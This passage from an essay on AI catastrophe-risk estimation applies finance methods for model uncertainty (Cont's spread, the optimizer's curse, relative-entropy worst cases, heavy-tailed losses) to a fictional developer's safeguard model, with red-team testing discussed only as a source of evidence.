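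The most serious problem is that almost nothing constrains P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give it. David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, criticizes a similar move in debates about the far future, where people give a dramatic claim a probability such as 1% with little evidence, then argue that the enormous stakes make it important. One can invent such claims endlessly. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he might give a probability below 10^(-100). Richard Yetter Chappell, whom he criticizes, answered that the 1% was only illustrative and that his point was about how expected value works. Chappell is right that a small chance of a very bad outcome can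 dominate a calculation, but anyone who relies on such a probability still has to defend it, as Thorstad argues.

If the safety argument fails, a reader is left with roughly what they would have believed without it, and that belief is one way to justify a number for the risk in that case. Before the physicists' reports, there was little reason to expect strangelets. There is more reason to expect a catastrophe from an AI system that has passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. With the 4.7% a year implied by the MIT and Queensland expert survey, the fictional system would break even at about 2%, though a figure for all the world's AI is probably too pessimistic for one system.

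### High stated risks and the optimizer's curse

The correction hardly matters for estimates like the survey's. It changes a stated risk by P(not A) × (P(X | not A) − stated risk). If the stated risk is 21.5%, the chance of unsoundness is 5% and the risk given an unsound argument is 50%, the total rises to 22.9%. If the risk given an unsound argument is 5%, the total falls to 20.7%. Price makes the related point that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, so the worry that tiny probabilities would forbid everything has little bearing on AI.

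High estimates, at least those taken from the top of a ranking, tend to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first when the error is in its favor. With three equally good options and estimates that have a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

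The effect shrinks as the real differences between the options grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected an error in their simulation, which raised the average overestimate for options one unit apart from 0.22 to 0.54. The error didn't change the paper's main conclusion, but it was the kind of calculation error that Ord and colleagues warned about a year later.

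If people rank threats by estimated probability, their estimate for the top one is likely to be too high. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, a blog post, simulates an evaluator ranking 100 threats, with about two-thirds of the estimates within a factor of 100 of the truth. In the median run, the evaluator overestimated the top threat by a factor of more than 50,000. A commenter objected that the simulation made the errors too large and the true risks too similar. With milder settings, the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. Errors that large are not absurd for an individual. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

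But the simulated evaluator works alone, and the distribution of true risks is a guess. The expert survey averaged many people's answers, and its interval for the top risk implies a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Even if all 24 risks were equally likely, choosing the highest of 24 averages with independent errors of that size would overstate that risk's probability by only about 5 points. This estimate excludes any mistake about a risk that most of the panel shared, which could be much larger.

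The curse also makes the lowest of several estimates likely to be too low, which matters more for a developer. A reader's comment on Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) gives the example of contractors bidding for a job, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. Suppose a developer compares three release plans, each with a true yearly risk of 0.002, and its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest of the three estimates will typically be about 0.0003. The developer would choose that plan and believe its risk was well within the tolerance, when the real risk was twice the tolerance.

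Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to start with a prior distribution for the true values and update it with each estimate. If the developer thinks that plans of this kind usually have a risk of around 0.001, and that their true risks vary about as much as its estimates err, an estimate of 0.0001 becomes about 0.0003, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Like the correction for unsound arguments, this moves an extreme estimate toward what one would have believed without it. It also has the same weakness, because somebody has to supply the probability distributions, as the lecture notes *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) point out. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates the probability in a safety claim from confidence in the argument for it, which makes the missing number easier to see but doesn't supply it.

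## Measuring the spread across rival threat models

The corrections for unsound arguments and for the optimizer's curse both depend on probabilities that someone has to guess. Cont's method measures model uncertainty without assigning each model a probability of being right. It takes a set of models that all fit the observations, applies each one to the same question, and reports how far apart the answers are.

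### The highest price minus the lowest

Cont designed the method for derivatives, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the price of something else, such as a share. Some derivatives trade so often that a bank can look up their prices. Others have no market price, so the bank values them with a mathematical model. The bank first calibrates the model by adjusting it until it reproduces the prices of the benchmark instruments, Cont's term for the contracts that do trade. Several very different models can reproduce those prices and still give different values for a contract that has no market price.

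If X is the contract's payoff and E_Q[X] is its value under a model Q, Cont's measure is

μ(X) = max E_Q[X] − min E_Q[X]

where Q runs through every model in the set that reproduces the benchmark prices. Real markets usually have a buying price and a selling price, so a model passes if its price falls between the two.

Cont's main example is a knock-out call. An ordinary call gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price on a fixed date. A knock-out call does the same, but becomes worthless if the asset's price reaches a barrier first. Cont valued one with a barrier at 110 using two models, one in which the asset's price moves continuously with varying volatility and one in which it sometimes jumps. The models give identical prices for a wide range of ordinary calls, including 3.5408 for one typical contract, but they price the knock-out call at 2.73 and 1.63 respectively. The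 gap of 1.10 is 40% of the higher figure, which Cont takes as the selling price. The models can disagree this much because a knock-out call's value depends on the path the asset's price takes as well as its final level, and the ordinary calls used as benchmarks leave that path largely undetermined.

The measure meets several requirements that Cont set in advance. It is expressed in money, so a bank can compare it with the contract's price and with its other risks. For a benchmark instrument, it can't exceed the gap between the buying and selling prices, because the instrument already has a market price. Trading in the underlying asset doesn't change it, and neither diversification nor adding benchmarks can increase it. A contract can therefore be risky and still have almost no model uncertainty. One of Cont's examples is a package of traded calls, which can lose money when the market moves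 but whose value is hardly in doubt because the bank can look up the price of each part.

Calibration can be slow for complicated models, and a realistic model may miss some of the benchmark prices. Cont's second version admits such models but penalizes them. It adds up a model's errors on the benchmarks and uses the total to pull the model's answer inward:

upper bound = max (E_Q[X] − total pricing error of Q)

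lower bound = min (E_Q[X] + total pricing error of Q)

Suppose a model values the contract at 3.00 but misprices the benchmarks by 0.40 in total. Its valuation counts as 2.60 toward the upper bound and 3.40 toward the lower one, so the model affects the range only if that valuation is extreme enough to outweigh the pricing errors. At least one model must fit the benchmarks exactly, or the upper bound could fall below the lower one. Cont suggests anchoring the range with a simple model that is easy to calibrate, then adding more realistic ones.

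### Where the main model sits in the range

The width of the range doesn't show whether the main model is near the top or the bottom. A bank may be either the buyer or the seller of a contract, so errors in both directions can hurt it. For a catastrophe, an estimate that is too low is usually much worse than one that is too high. Barrieu and Scandolo (2013), in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, define two measures that take the main model's position into account:

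absolute measure = highest risk / stated risk − 1

relative measure = (highest risk − stated risk) / (highest risk − lowest risk)

The absolute measure is 0 when the main model gives the highest risk in the set, and it has no upper limit. Adding models can raise it but never lower it. The relative measure runs from 0, when the main model gives the highest risk, to 1, when it gives the lowest, and adding a model can move it either way. Barrieu and Scandolo also propose a local measure that uses only models very close to the main one. They recommend it when the main model is almost certainly right, which is not the case for AI risk.

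### From prices to catastrophe probabilities

To use these measures for AI, imagine a contract that pays 1 if the catastrophe happens within the year and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff under a threat model is just the probability of catastrophe under that model. The other parts of Cont's method then have rough counterparts:

| In finance | For a catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|
| Contract without a market price | The catastrophe, as a payoff of 1 or 0 |
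| Benchmark instruments | Uplift studies, incident counts, red-team results and resolved forecasts |
| Buying and selling prices | The margin of error around each observation |
| Calibrated pricing models | Threat models whose predictions fall within every margin |
| Highest price minus lowest | Highest catastrophe probability minus lowest |

A threat model in which amateurs use AI to build weapons implies, for example, that novices with AI help should do noticeably better at related laboratory tasks than novices without it. An uplift study can test this by comparing the two groups. The same threat model may imply that a certain number of failed attempts and smaller attacks should have happened by now. Incident counts can test this, though with a wide margin of error because so many incidents go unreported. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can check the safeguard failure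 rates assumed in a threat model. Experts supply the remaining numbers, and their past forecasts can be checked to see whether they were right about smaller questions.

In the fictional case, the three threat models put the yearly risk at 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.005. Without any calibration, the measures are:

spread = 0.005 − 0.00001 = 0.00499

absolute measure = 0.005 / 0.0001 − 1 = 49

relative measure = (0.005 − 0.0001) / (0.005 − 0.00001) = 0.98

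The spread is about five times the tolerance. The highest risk estimate is 50 times the stated risk, and 98% of the range lies above the main model's estimate. That share falls to 63% on a logarithmic scale, which treats each tenfold change as equally large.

Now suppose a red team runs 400 simulated years of attacks against each safeguard separately, and each safeguard fails in 40 of them. Allowing for the margin of error, the failure rate is roughly 7% to 13%. The stronger-safeguards model predicts 5.6%, so it drops out of the set, while the shared-weakness model predicts 10.4% and stays. The new benchmark has reduced the spread, as Cont requires, but by less than 2%, and only at the low-risk end. The relative measure rises to 1 because the main model now gives the lowest risk estimate of those left.

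It would be much more useful for the red team to attack all four safeguards together for 600 simulated years. The team would have a 94% chance of seeing no total failure under the main model, but only a 5% chance under the shared-weakness model. A clean result would be good evidence against the shared weakness if the testers were capable of finding it. Developers should choose benchmarks on which the rival models make different predictions, even if other tests are cheaper or more familiar.

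The penalized version of Cont's measure works badly for catastrophe probabilities. Cont can subtract a pricing error from a price because both are sums of money. In the fictional case, the shared-weakness model's error is only 0.0044 on each safeguard, but the errors on all four add up to about 0.018. Subtracting that from the model's catastrophe risk of 0.005 gives a negative number. The main model, which fits the tests exactly, then sets both bounds at 0.0001, so the measured model uncertainty is zero. The penalties have removed the influence of the only threat model that predicts a serious risk, because of errors too small for the red team to detect. A developer could scale the penalties down, but it would have to decide how much catastrophe probability to subtract for each percentage point of error on a safeguard test, and there is no market rate to use.

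### Benchmarks that don't reach the catastrophe

Even in finance, a benchmark constrains only the parts of a model that affect it. Cont describes a family of models that all fit the market prices of about 150 options on the DAX, the German share index, on one day in June 2001. The models' near-term volatilities still differed widely, because near-term volatility has little effect on the prices of short-term options.

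AI benchmarks have the same weakness, but worse, because they measure minor harms and the estimate is about catastrophes. A record of thousands of phishing attacks is compatible with almost any view about engineered pandemics. The observations also go out of date. Cont's method requires a bank to recalibrate its models as market prices change, and traders supply new prices all day. A red-team result applies to one system with one set of safeguards, so the next release may need new tests.

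Cont warns that without benchmarks, a measure of model risk can range "between zero and infinity". A probability can't exceed 1, which limits the spread, but the limit is too high to be useful. With a stated risk of 0.0001, the absolute measure could be as high as 9,999.

AI developers also can't hedge model uncertainty as banks do. A bank with too much of it can buy benchmark instruments that offset part of it, but no collection of smaller AI incidents will compensate for a catastrophe. The nearest substitute is a precaution that works under every threat model considered. Suppose the fictional developer added a fifth safeguard that failed only one time in ten, even when the shared flaw had disabled the other four. All three risks would fall tenfold, and so would the spread. But the highest risk would barely change if the flaw disabled the fifth safeguard as well.

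Reinsurance contracts and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, come closer to this situation than knock-out calls do. Nobody trades the underlying losses, and there are few ways to hedge them. *Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance and CAT Bonds under Climate Uncertainty* (2026) therefore prices each contract under a set of plausible scenarios and reports the lowest and highest prices. It presents the result as a range over those scenarios, not as a bound that holds under every model. Ranges of AI risk should be described the same way, especially since there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to insurers' records of past storms.

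### Whoever picks the set picks the answer

Once the benchmarks stop doing most of the work, the result depends on which models somebody chose to include. In the fictional case, a single addition or removal can change it completely:

| Model set | Spread | Absolute measure | Relative measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 0.00499 | 49 | 0.98 |
| Without the shared-weakness model | 0.00009 | 0 | 0 |
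| Without the stronger-safeguards model | 0.0049 | 49 | 1 |
| All three, plus a model with a yearly risk of 0.05 | 0.04999 | 499 | 0.998 |

In the second row, the developer can report that it compared its main model with a rival and found no model risk by either of Barrieu and Scandolo's measures. In the last row, adding one very pessimistic critic raises the absolute measure tenfold. Adding a weighted mixture of models already in the set never changes the range, because the mixture's estimate always falls inside it. For the same reason, the range can't show how plausible its ends are. Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, consider mixtures whose weights might come from a regulator's beliefs, but this brings back the probabilities that Cont wanted to avoid.

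The choice of models is difficult in finance too, where *Disentangling Price, Risk and Model Risk* (2017) calls the choice of a pricing measure "an important and problematic issue". But Cont could rely on a rough consensus among traders about which pricing models were standard for each type of asset. There is no similar consensus about threat models for AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cites unknown threat models as a major obstacle to risk-based regulation of advanced AI, along with the lack of agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, analysts usually deal with disagreement by discussing it or describing several scenarios, and seldom model it explicitly. Those scenarios could start a model set, but most would need probabilities first.

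A narrow spread can also come from a set whose members are too much alike. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates collected from language models. The middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026, but only 3.4 points among those released later. A reviewer who consulted only the newer models would find less uncertainty, although the danger might be the same. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

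A developer can make the choice of threat models less arbitrary by setting the rules for including them before anyone calculates the results, and by letting critics nominate some of the models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that deliberately brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. A set of models from such a group could still miss something important, but its gaps would be less likely to reflect one organization's assumptions.

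### Parameters and structure

People who study model risk often separate uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about its structure. Cont considers the distinction irrelevant, because each value of a parameter defines a different model, and one can always build a larger model with a parameter that selects among structures. His measure works the same way for both kinds of uncertainty. *Affine processes under parameter uncertainty* (2018) applies it within a single family of interest-rate models.

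The fictional case supports him. Let q be the yearly probability of a flaw that disables every safeguard at once. Then

yearly risk = q + (1 − q) × 0.0001

This formula gives the main model when q = 0 and the shared-weakness model when q = 0.0049, so the two models differ only in the value of q.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail. The layers are technical limits on AI's power, a ban on developing extremely powerful AI, alignment of its goals with human survival, and oversight that can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Grossi objects that people would probably use aligned AI to oversee other AI, so if alignment fails, some methods of oversight fail with it. He raises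 the chance that oversight fails to 75%, which makes the risk 9.4%. When he also counts a successful ban as a form of oversight, the risk becomes 10.4%. His objection is about how the layers are related, but he represents it by changing the value of one parameter. The exact figures are only illustrative, since they come from treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial.

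The distinction matters in practice because people vary the parameters they have written down and forget the ones they have fixed without saying so. The 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much this can affect an estimate. It reports a survey of 42 people about six steps, all of them necessary, between the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities across all areas) and an existential catastrophe caused by an AGI out of human control. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

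The author then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the product small, and no high answer can offset it, so just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%. About 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean, which very small values pull down sharply. The simple average of the simulated risks was much higher, and it equals the overall probability of catastrophe if each simulated risk is equally likely to be the true one. The choice of average can decide whether a system passes. If the main model and the shared-weakness model were equally likely, the geometric mean of their risks would be 0.0007, within the fictional tolerance, but the probability of catastrophe would be 0.00255, well above it.

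The more basic objection is that the essay held the model's structure fixed. All 5,000 simulations assumed that the catastrophe needed all six steps. A model with several separate routes to disaster can give a very different answer from similar inputs. If six independent events each have a 40% probability, a catastrophe that requires all of them has a probability of 0.4%, while one that requires at least one of them has a probability of 95%. Real threat models fall between these extremes, and uncertainty about where they fall is likely to matter more than whether one of the inputs should be 40% or 50%.

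The essay's author acknowledges this limitation. He or she found only one published model of AI risk with a suitable structure, and warned that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the answers for different steps are correlated. The model also assumes that only one AGI is ever invented, so it leaves out the possibility that people contain the first one and lose control of the next. As a check, the author merged some steps, reducing the total from six to four, and the geometric mean hardly changed. But this provides little evidence about other structures, because the shorter model still requires every step to happen.

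More detailed studies can have the same limitation. In the cyber-misuse study, Murray and colleagues found that the distribution of total yearly risk widened in almost every scenario as they assumed more capable AI. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so better data on any one factor would not narrow the range much. But these distributions also come from varying the inputs to nine fixed scenarios, with SaferAI's term for outside causes still set to zero. Cont's larger model would vary that term as well.

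## Worst cases within a set distance of the main model

A hand-written set of models omits any model that nobody thought to propose. Another method from finance considers every probability distribution within a set distance of the main model, including those nobody has described, and reports the highest expected loss among them. Breuer and Csiszár's *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (2013) proposed this as a measure of the risk that a bank has the wrong distribution for the prices and rates its losses depend on. Paul Glasserman and Xingbo Xu's *Robust Risk Measurement and Model Risk* (2014) takes the same approach.

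### Relative entropy and the tilted distribution

The method needs a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the main model gives outcome x the probability p(x) and a rival gives it q(x), the relative entropy of the rival is

D = sum over all x of q(x) × ln(q(x) / p(x))

D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Swapping p and q changes D, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. If the rival is correct, D is the average amount of evidence each observation provides for it over the main model. One unit of evidence means the data are about 2.7 times as likely under the rival as under the main model. If D is small, it takes a lot of data to tell the two models apart.

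The user picks a radius r, and the method considers every distribution with D no larger than r. Together these are called a ball around the main model. The task is then to find the distribution in the ball with the highest expected loss. Shifting probability from mild outcomes to severe ones raises the expected loss, but it also raises D. To balance the two, we put a price of 1/θ on each unit of D and look for the q that maximizes

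sum of q(x) × L(x) − (1/θ) × sum of q(x) × ln(q(x) / p(x))

where L(x) is the loss in outcome x and the probabilities q(x) must add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero gives

L(x) − (1/θ) × (ln(q(x) / p(x)) + 1) − constant = 0

and solving for q(x) gives

q(x) = p(x) × e^(θL(x)) / (average of e^(θL) under the main model)

This step is known as exponential tilting. The worst case multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. One then raises θ from zero until D reaches r. (Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's rule for choosing actions under model uncertainty uses the same tilting, often with a fixed price on D instead of a fixed radius.)

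The results are moderate for everyday financial losses. Suppose that in a bank's main model, the loss on a portfolio is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million. Tilting moves the distribution upward without changing its shape, and the expected loss rises by √(2r) standard deviations, or $1.4 million for r = 0.01 and $4.5 million for r = 0.1. If the losses follow an exponential distribution, the expected loss rises by 15% and 52% for the same two radii.

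### The worst case for a yes-or-no catastrophe

In the fictional case there are only two outcomes that matter, so the loss is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the stated risk, the worst case q is the value above p that solves

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) = r

In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) derive a general version of this equation for the chance that a loss exceeds some level. It has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it easily.

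| Stated yearly risk | Worst case at r = 0.01 | Worst case at r = 0.1 | Radius at which the worst case reaches the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0038 | 0.023 | 0.0014 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.0059 |
| One in a trillion | 0.0005 | 0.0047 | 0.020 |

A radius of 0.01, which raised an exponential loss by 15%, makes the fictional developer's worst-case risk 38 times the stated risk and almost four times the tolerance. The worst case depends far more on the radius than on the stated risk. Cutting the stated risk by a factor of 100 lowers the worst case by a factor of only about 2.4, while a tenfold increase in the radius raises it six to nine times. To stay within the tolerance at r = 0.01, the developer would need a stated risk of about 1 in 60 million, which would take eight independent safeguards instead of four.

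The reason is the logarithm in D. Making the catastrophe 100 times less likely under the main model adds only ln 100, or about 4.6, to D for each unit of probability that the worst case moves there. Birghila and colleagues' results for extreme losses are similar. As the main model's probability p of exceeding some level shrinks toward zero, the worst-case probability under relative entropy shrinks only in proportion to 1 / ln(1/p).

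The fictional system reaches the tolerance at a radius of 0.0014, which is tiny in terms of evidence. At that distance there is a rival whose yearly risk is 0.001, ten times the stated figure. If this rival were correct, obtaining one unit of evidence for it would take about 700 yearly observations on average. Even that average makes the rival seem slightly easier to detect than it is, because nearly all of the evidence would come from catastrophes. About half of all 700-year records would contain none, and would slightly favor the main model.

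The method does find an important possibility that the developer missed, a flaw that sometimes disables all four safeguards. If we count each combination of safeguard failures as a separate outcome, tilting raises the probability that all four fail and lowers the probability of every other combination by the same proportion. Such a flaw has exactly this effect. At a radius of 0.0147, the worst case is the shared-weakness model, even though the method doesn't require anyone to specify a shared weakness beforehand.

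The stronger-safeguards model is at a distance of 0.050, more than three times as far from the main model as the more dangerous shared-weakness model. As in the red-team example, tests of single safeguards would rule out the stronger-safeguards model long before the shared-weakness model. Relative entropy measures how easily data could distinguish two models, and a model that is hard to distinguish from the main model can still imply a much higher risk.

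### Milder measures of distance

The worst case is less severe if the model's structure is right and only its parameters are in doubt. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) study how much a small change in a parameter can change the probability of a rare event. They show that the classical bound, which uses Fisher information, is nearly useless for rare events because it grows in proportion to 1/√p, where p is the event's probability. Their bound instead uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes relative entropy.

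Suppose that each of the four safeguards has a failure probability of 0.101 instead of 0.1. The risk is then about 4% higher. The classical bound would allow an increase of up to 67%, whereas the bound from Dupuis and colleagues is 4%, which is correct to a first approximation. But this calculation still treats the safeguards as independent, so it shows the effect of a small error in their failure probability, not the effect of a flaw they share.

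Analysts who want to allow for structural errors can also measure distance differently. One alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (q/p − 1)² under the main model. Another is to cap the ratio q/p, so that no outcome can be more than, say, ten times as likely as it is under the main model.

| Measure of distance | Worst case from 0.0001 | Worst case from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
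| Relative entropy, r = 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.0016 |
| Chi-squared divergence, r = 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Cap of 10 on the ratio | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Under the last two, a developer that really reduces its stated risk gets much more credit for it. But the cap is just a safety factor, and using it assumes that the main model's estimate is never too low by more than a factor of ten. The chi-squared figures are hard to compare with the relative-entropy ones because a radius of 0.01 means something different for each measure. Breuer and Csiszár found no set of principles that singles out relative entropy, or any other measure, as the correct one for assessing risk. The choice of measure can determine whether a system passes, so a developer should make it before seeing the results.

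### Choosing the radius

Breuer and Csiszár write that the radius "has to be chosen by hand" to reflect how uncertain the user is. This is a large gap, because the method's answer depends mostly on the radius. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) explain in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* that when the main model comes from data, the user can choose a radius that gives statistical guarantees. They contrast this with risk management, where people often start from a model that somebody specified in advance, such as a regulator's model for calculating capital, and only aim for a radius large enough to protect against misspecification. Estimates of AI catastrophe also nearly always start from a model specified in advance.

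With enough data, there are several good ways to set the radius. For a yes-or-no event, standard large-sample theory gives a radius of about 1.92/n for 95% confidence after n observations. The fictional developer needs a radius below 0.0014, which would take nearly 1,400 years of records. Even then the approximation would be poor, because it is accurate only when the event has happened several times.

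Another option is to measure the distance between the fitted model and the raw data. Birghila and colleagues do this with 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, each above one million kroner. They fit a standard curve for extreme values to the largest 5% of the claims, under which a loss twice as large is about four times rarer. They estimate the radius for two distance measures other than relative entropy, and find that the worst cases are only slightly more pessimistic than the ordinary 95% confidence intervals. They take this as a sign that the curve is a good model for these claims.

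Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *Robust measurement of (heavy-tailed) risks*, choose the radius with model confidence sets. A model confidence set contains the candidate models that remain after statistical tests eliminate those that perform significantly worse than the best. The differences among the remaining models indicate how much model risk to allow for. This approach is attractive for AI because it accounts for differences in model structure as well as sampling error. However, the tests need outcomes on which to compare the candidates. Because there are no catastrophes to count, a developer could run the tests only on data from safeguard tests and minor incidents, which would eliminate neither the main model nor the shared-weakness model.

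Three approaches remain usable without a record of catastrophes, though none is very satisfying. One is to make the ball just large enough to include a rival model that critics take seriously. To include the shared-weakness model, the radius must be 0.0147. The worst-case yearly risk of catastrophe is then 0.005, which is the same as the rival model's, so the calculation adds no information. The developer might learn more by using the same radius for a different question, such as the expected number of deaths.

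The radius could also be based on a past error. For the space shuttle, NASA engineers estimated a risk of about 1 in 100, while managers estimated 1 in 100,000. The relative entropy of the engineers' estimate from the managers' is 0.059, and using that as the radius in the fictional case gives a worst case of about 0.015 a year. But if the engineers were right, the managers' figure was also too low by a factor of 1,000, and multiplying the fictional risk by that factor gives 0.1 a year. The shuttle history gives no reason to prefer either correction.

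Relative entropy adds up over independent observations, so a radius of 0.01 per year is 0.1 per decade. A developer that borrows a radius from another field therefore has to know whether it applied to a year, a launch, a trade or a whole data set.

The remaining approach is to report the break-even radius and let readers judge it, much as with the break-even chance that a safety argument is unsound. For the fictional system, a rival model within 0.0014 of the main model could clearly be true, since no realistic record of catastrophes would rule it out. Joint tests of all four safeguards could provide better evidence, but only to the extent that the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

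### When losses have no natural limit

So far the catastrophe has had a single fixed size. Real catastrophes vary, and the largest ones may account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that the chance of a loss above x billion dollars is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. The main model's expected loss is then $2 billion. Now let the worst case at r = 0.01 concentrate on losses above a chosen level:

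| Loss exceeds | Probability under the main model | Worst-case probability | Contribution to the expected loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.0001 | 0.0038 | $0.38 billion |
| $1,000 billion | 0.000001 | 0.0016 | $1.6 billion |
| $1,000,000 billion | One in a trillion | 0.0005 | $520 billion |

The probabilities are the same as in the yes-or-no case. They fall more slowly than the loss grows, so the contribution rises without limit and there is no finite worst case.

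Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, prove that this happens for a broad class of models. Moving a little probability to a very large loss adds to the distance from the main model, by an amount that depends on the logarithm of how unlikely that loss is under the main model. If losses have an exponential distribution, this logarithm grows in proportion to the loss, so the added distance keeps pace with the increase in expected loss and the worst case is finite. If the probability of large losses falls more slowly than that, as with the lognormal distribution and power laws like the one above, the added distance grows more slowly than the expected loss and the worst case is infinite.

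Reducing the allowed distance doesn't make the worst case finite. For any heavy-tailed alternative within a finite distance of the main model, Kruse and colleagues construct another with the same kind of tail that is arbitrarily close to the main model. It differs from the main model only above some very high level of loss. A developer would therefore get an infinite worst case whether it was 99.9% confident in its loss model or had barely any confidence in it.

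Jin and colleagues tabulate the results for a measure called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes:

| Distribution of losses in the main model | Relative entropy | Polynomial divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Finite | Finite |
| Weibull | Depends on the parameters | Finite |
| Lognormal | Infinite | Finite |
| Power law (Pareto) | Infinite | Depends on the parameters |
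| Student's t | Infinite | Depends on the parameters |

Polynomial divergences, such as chi-squared, penalize a large ratio q/p by a power of that ratio (the table covers powers above 1). According to Kruse and colleagues, Glasserman and Xu proposed them for heavy-tailed models. They usually make the worst case finite, but only by excluding many heavier tails. For example, the ball around a lognormal model contains lognormal distributions with a somewhat larger spread but no power laws. Someone who worries that the main model underestimates the chance of extreme losses would therefore be excluding many of the distributions that concern them.

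Power-law models fare better because the ball does contain heavier power laws, but the margin can be narrow. In Birghila and colleagues' formulas, the chi-squared worst case halves the tail index, which determines how fast the chance of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. The Danish claims have a tail index of 2.03, so the worst case has an index just above 1. At an index of 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. If the data had a slightly heavier tail, with an index of 2 or below, the expected loss in the chi-squared worst case would also have been infinite.

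### Attempts to keep the worst case finite

One remedy is to truncate the main model at some maximum loss. Kruse and colleagues mention earlier proposals to do this and object that the cutoff "always remains somewhat arbitrary". Any sensible cutoff would remove the last row of the 1/x² example, because a million billion dollars is several times what the world produces in a year.

Deaths can't exceed the world's population, which makes the worst-case figure finite, but that figure may not be useful. Suppose a main model put the yearly chance of human extinction at one in a trillion. The expected toll from extinction would be less than one hundredth of a death per year, but the worst case at r = 0.01 would be about 4 million deaths a year. Nearly all of that figure comes from an outcome about which the developer has no data.

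Kruse and colleagues' own solution is a new family of divergences between relative entropy and the polynomial ones. The user chooses a number θ (unrelated to the θ in the tilting formula) that limits how heavy a rival model's tail can be. Any θ above 1 excludes rivals with an infinite expected loss but still allows some power laws in a ball around a lognormal model. Kruse and colleagues test the new divergences on radiation from solar flares, which spacecraft designers have to plan for. Their main model is a Weibull distribution restricted to its most severe 5% of outcomes, with a mean of 24.17. They set the radius so that a polynomial divergence would put the worst case 10% above that mean.

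In 15 of the 20 combinations of settings that Kruse and colleagues tried, the new worst case added less than 1 percentage point to the 10% margin. In the most extreme combination, it added 34 points. They rightly conclude that polynomial divergences can substantially underestimate model risk, but the results depend heavily on θ and the radius, and a risk manager would have to justify both. They think an engineer would usually have some idea of a realistic θ, but they call the choice of radius "more intricate".

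More recent work tries to learn the tail from data. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations in a sample. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a level high enough to count as extreme but low enough that many observations exceed it.
2. Keep the data below that level as they are, and use the losses above it to estimate how fast the tail falls. Extend the tail at that rate to losses larger than any in the data.
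3. Calculate the worst case over a ball around this model, with a divergence that grows so fast that it excludes any tail heavier than the fitted one.

In a simulation with heavy-tailed losses, Deo's method estimated the average of the worst 1% of losses at 1.1 times its true value, while the chi-squared worst case around the same model was 1.9 times. With a normal distribution as the main model, the chi-squared worst case was only 0.3 times the true value. A worst case around a badly chosen model can therefore still be far too low.

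Deo also used the Danish fire claims, taking 30 samples of 200 claims each. In 26 of them, the new method's estimate was less conservative than the chi-squared estimate but still at or above the figure for the full data set. The method also worked fairly well when 10% of simulated losses came from a different distribution. Its worst case was then at or above the true value in 87% to 93% of trials.

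This approach is promising for insurers, but for AI it runs into the same lack of data as before. The problem is worse here because the third step rules out any tail heavier than the one estimated in the second. A developer could fit a tail to losses from AI-enabled fraud and extend it to losses a thousand times larger, but that would be reasonable only if the same process produced both the largest losses and the smaller ones. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would arise from a different process than fraud does. If the processes differ, the ball excludes the true distribution, however large its radius.

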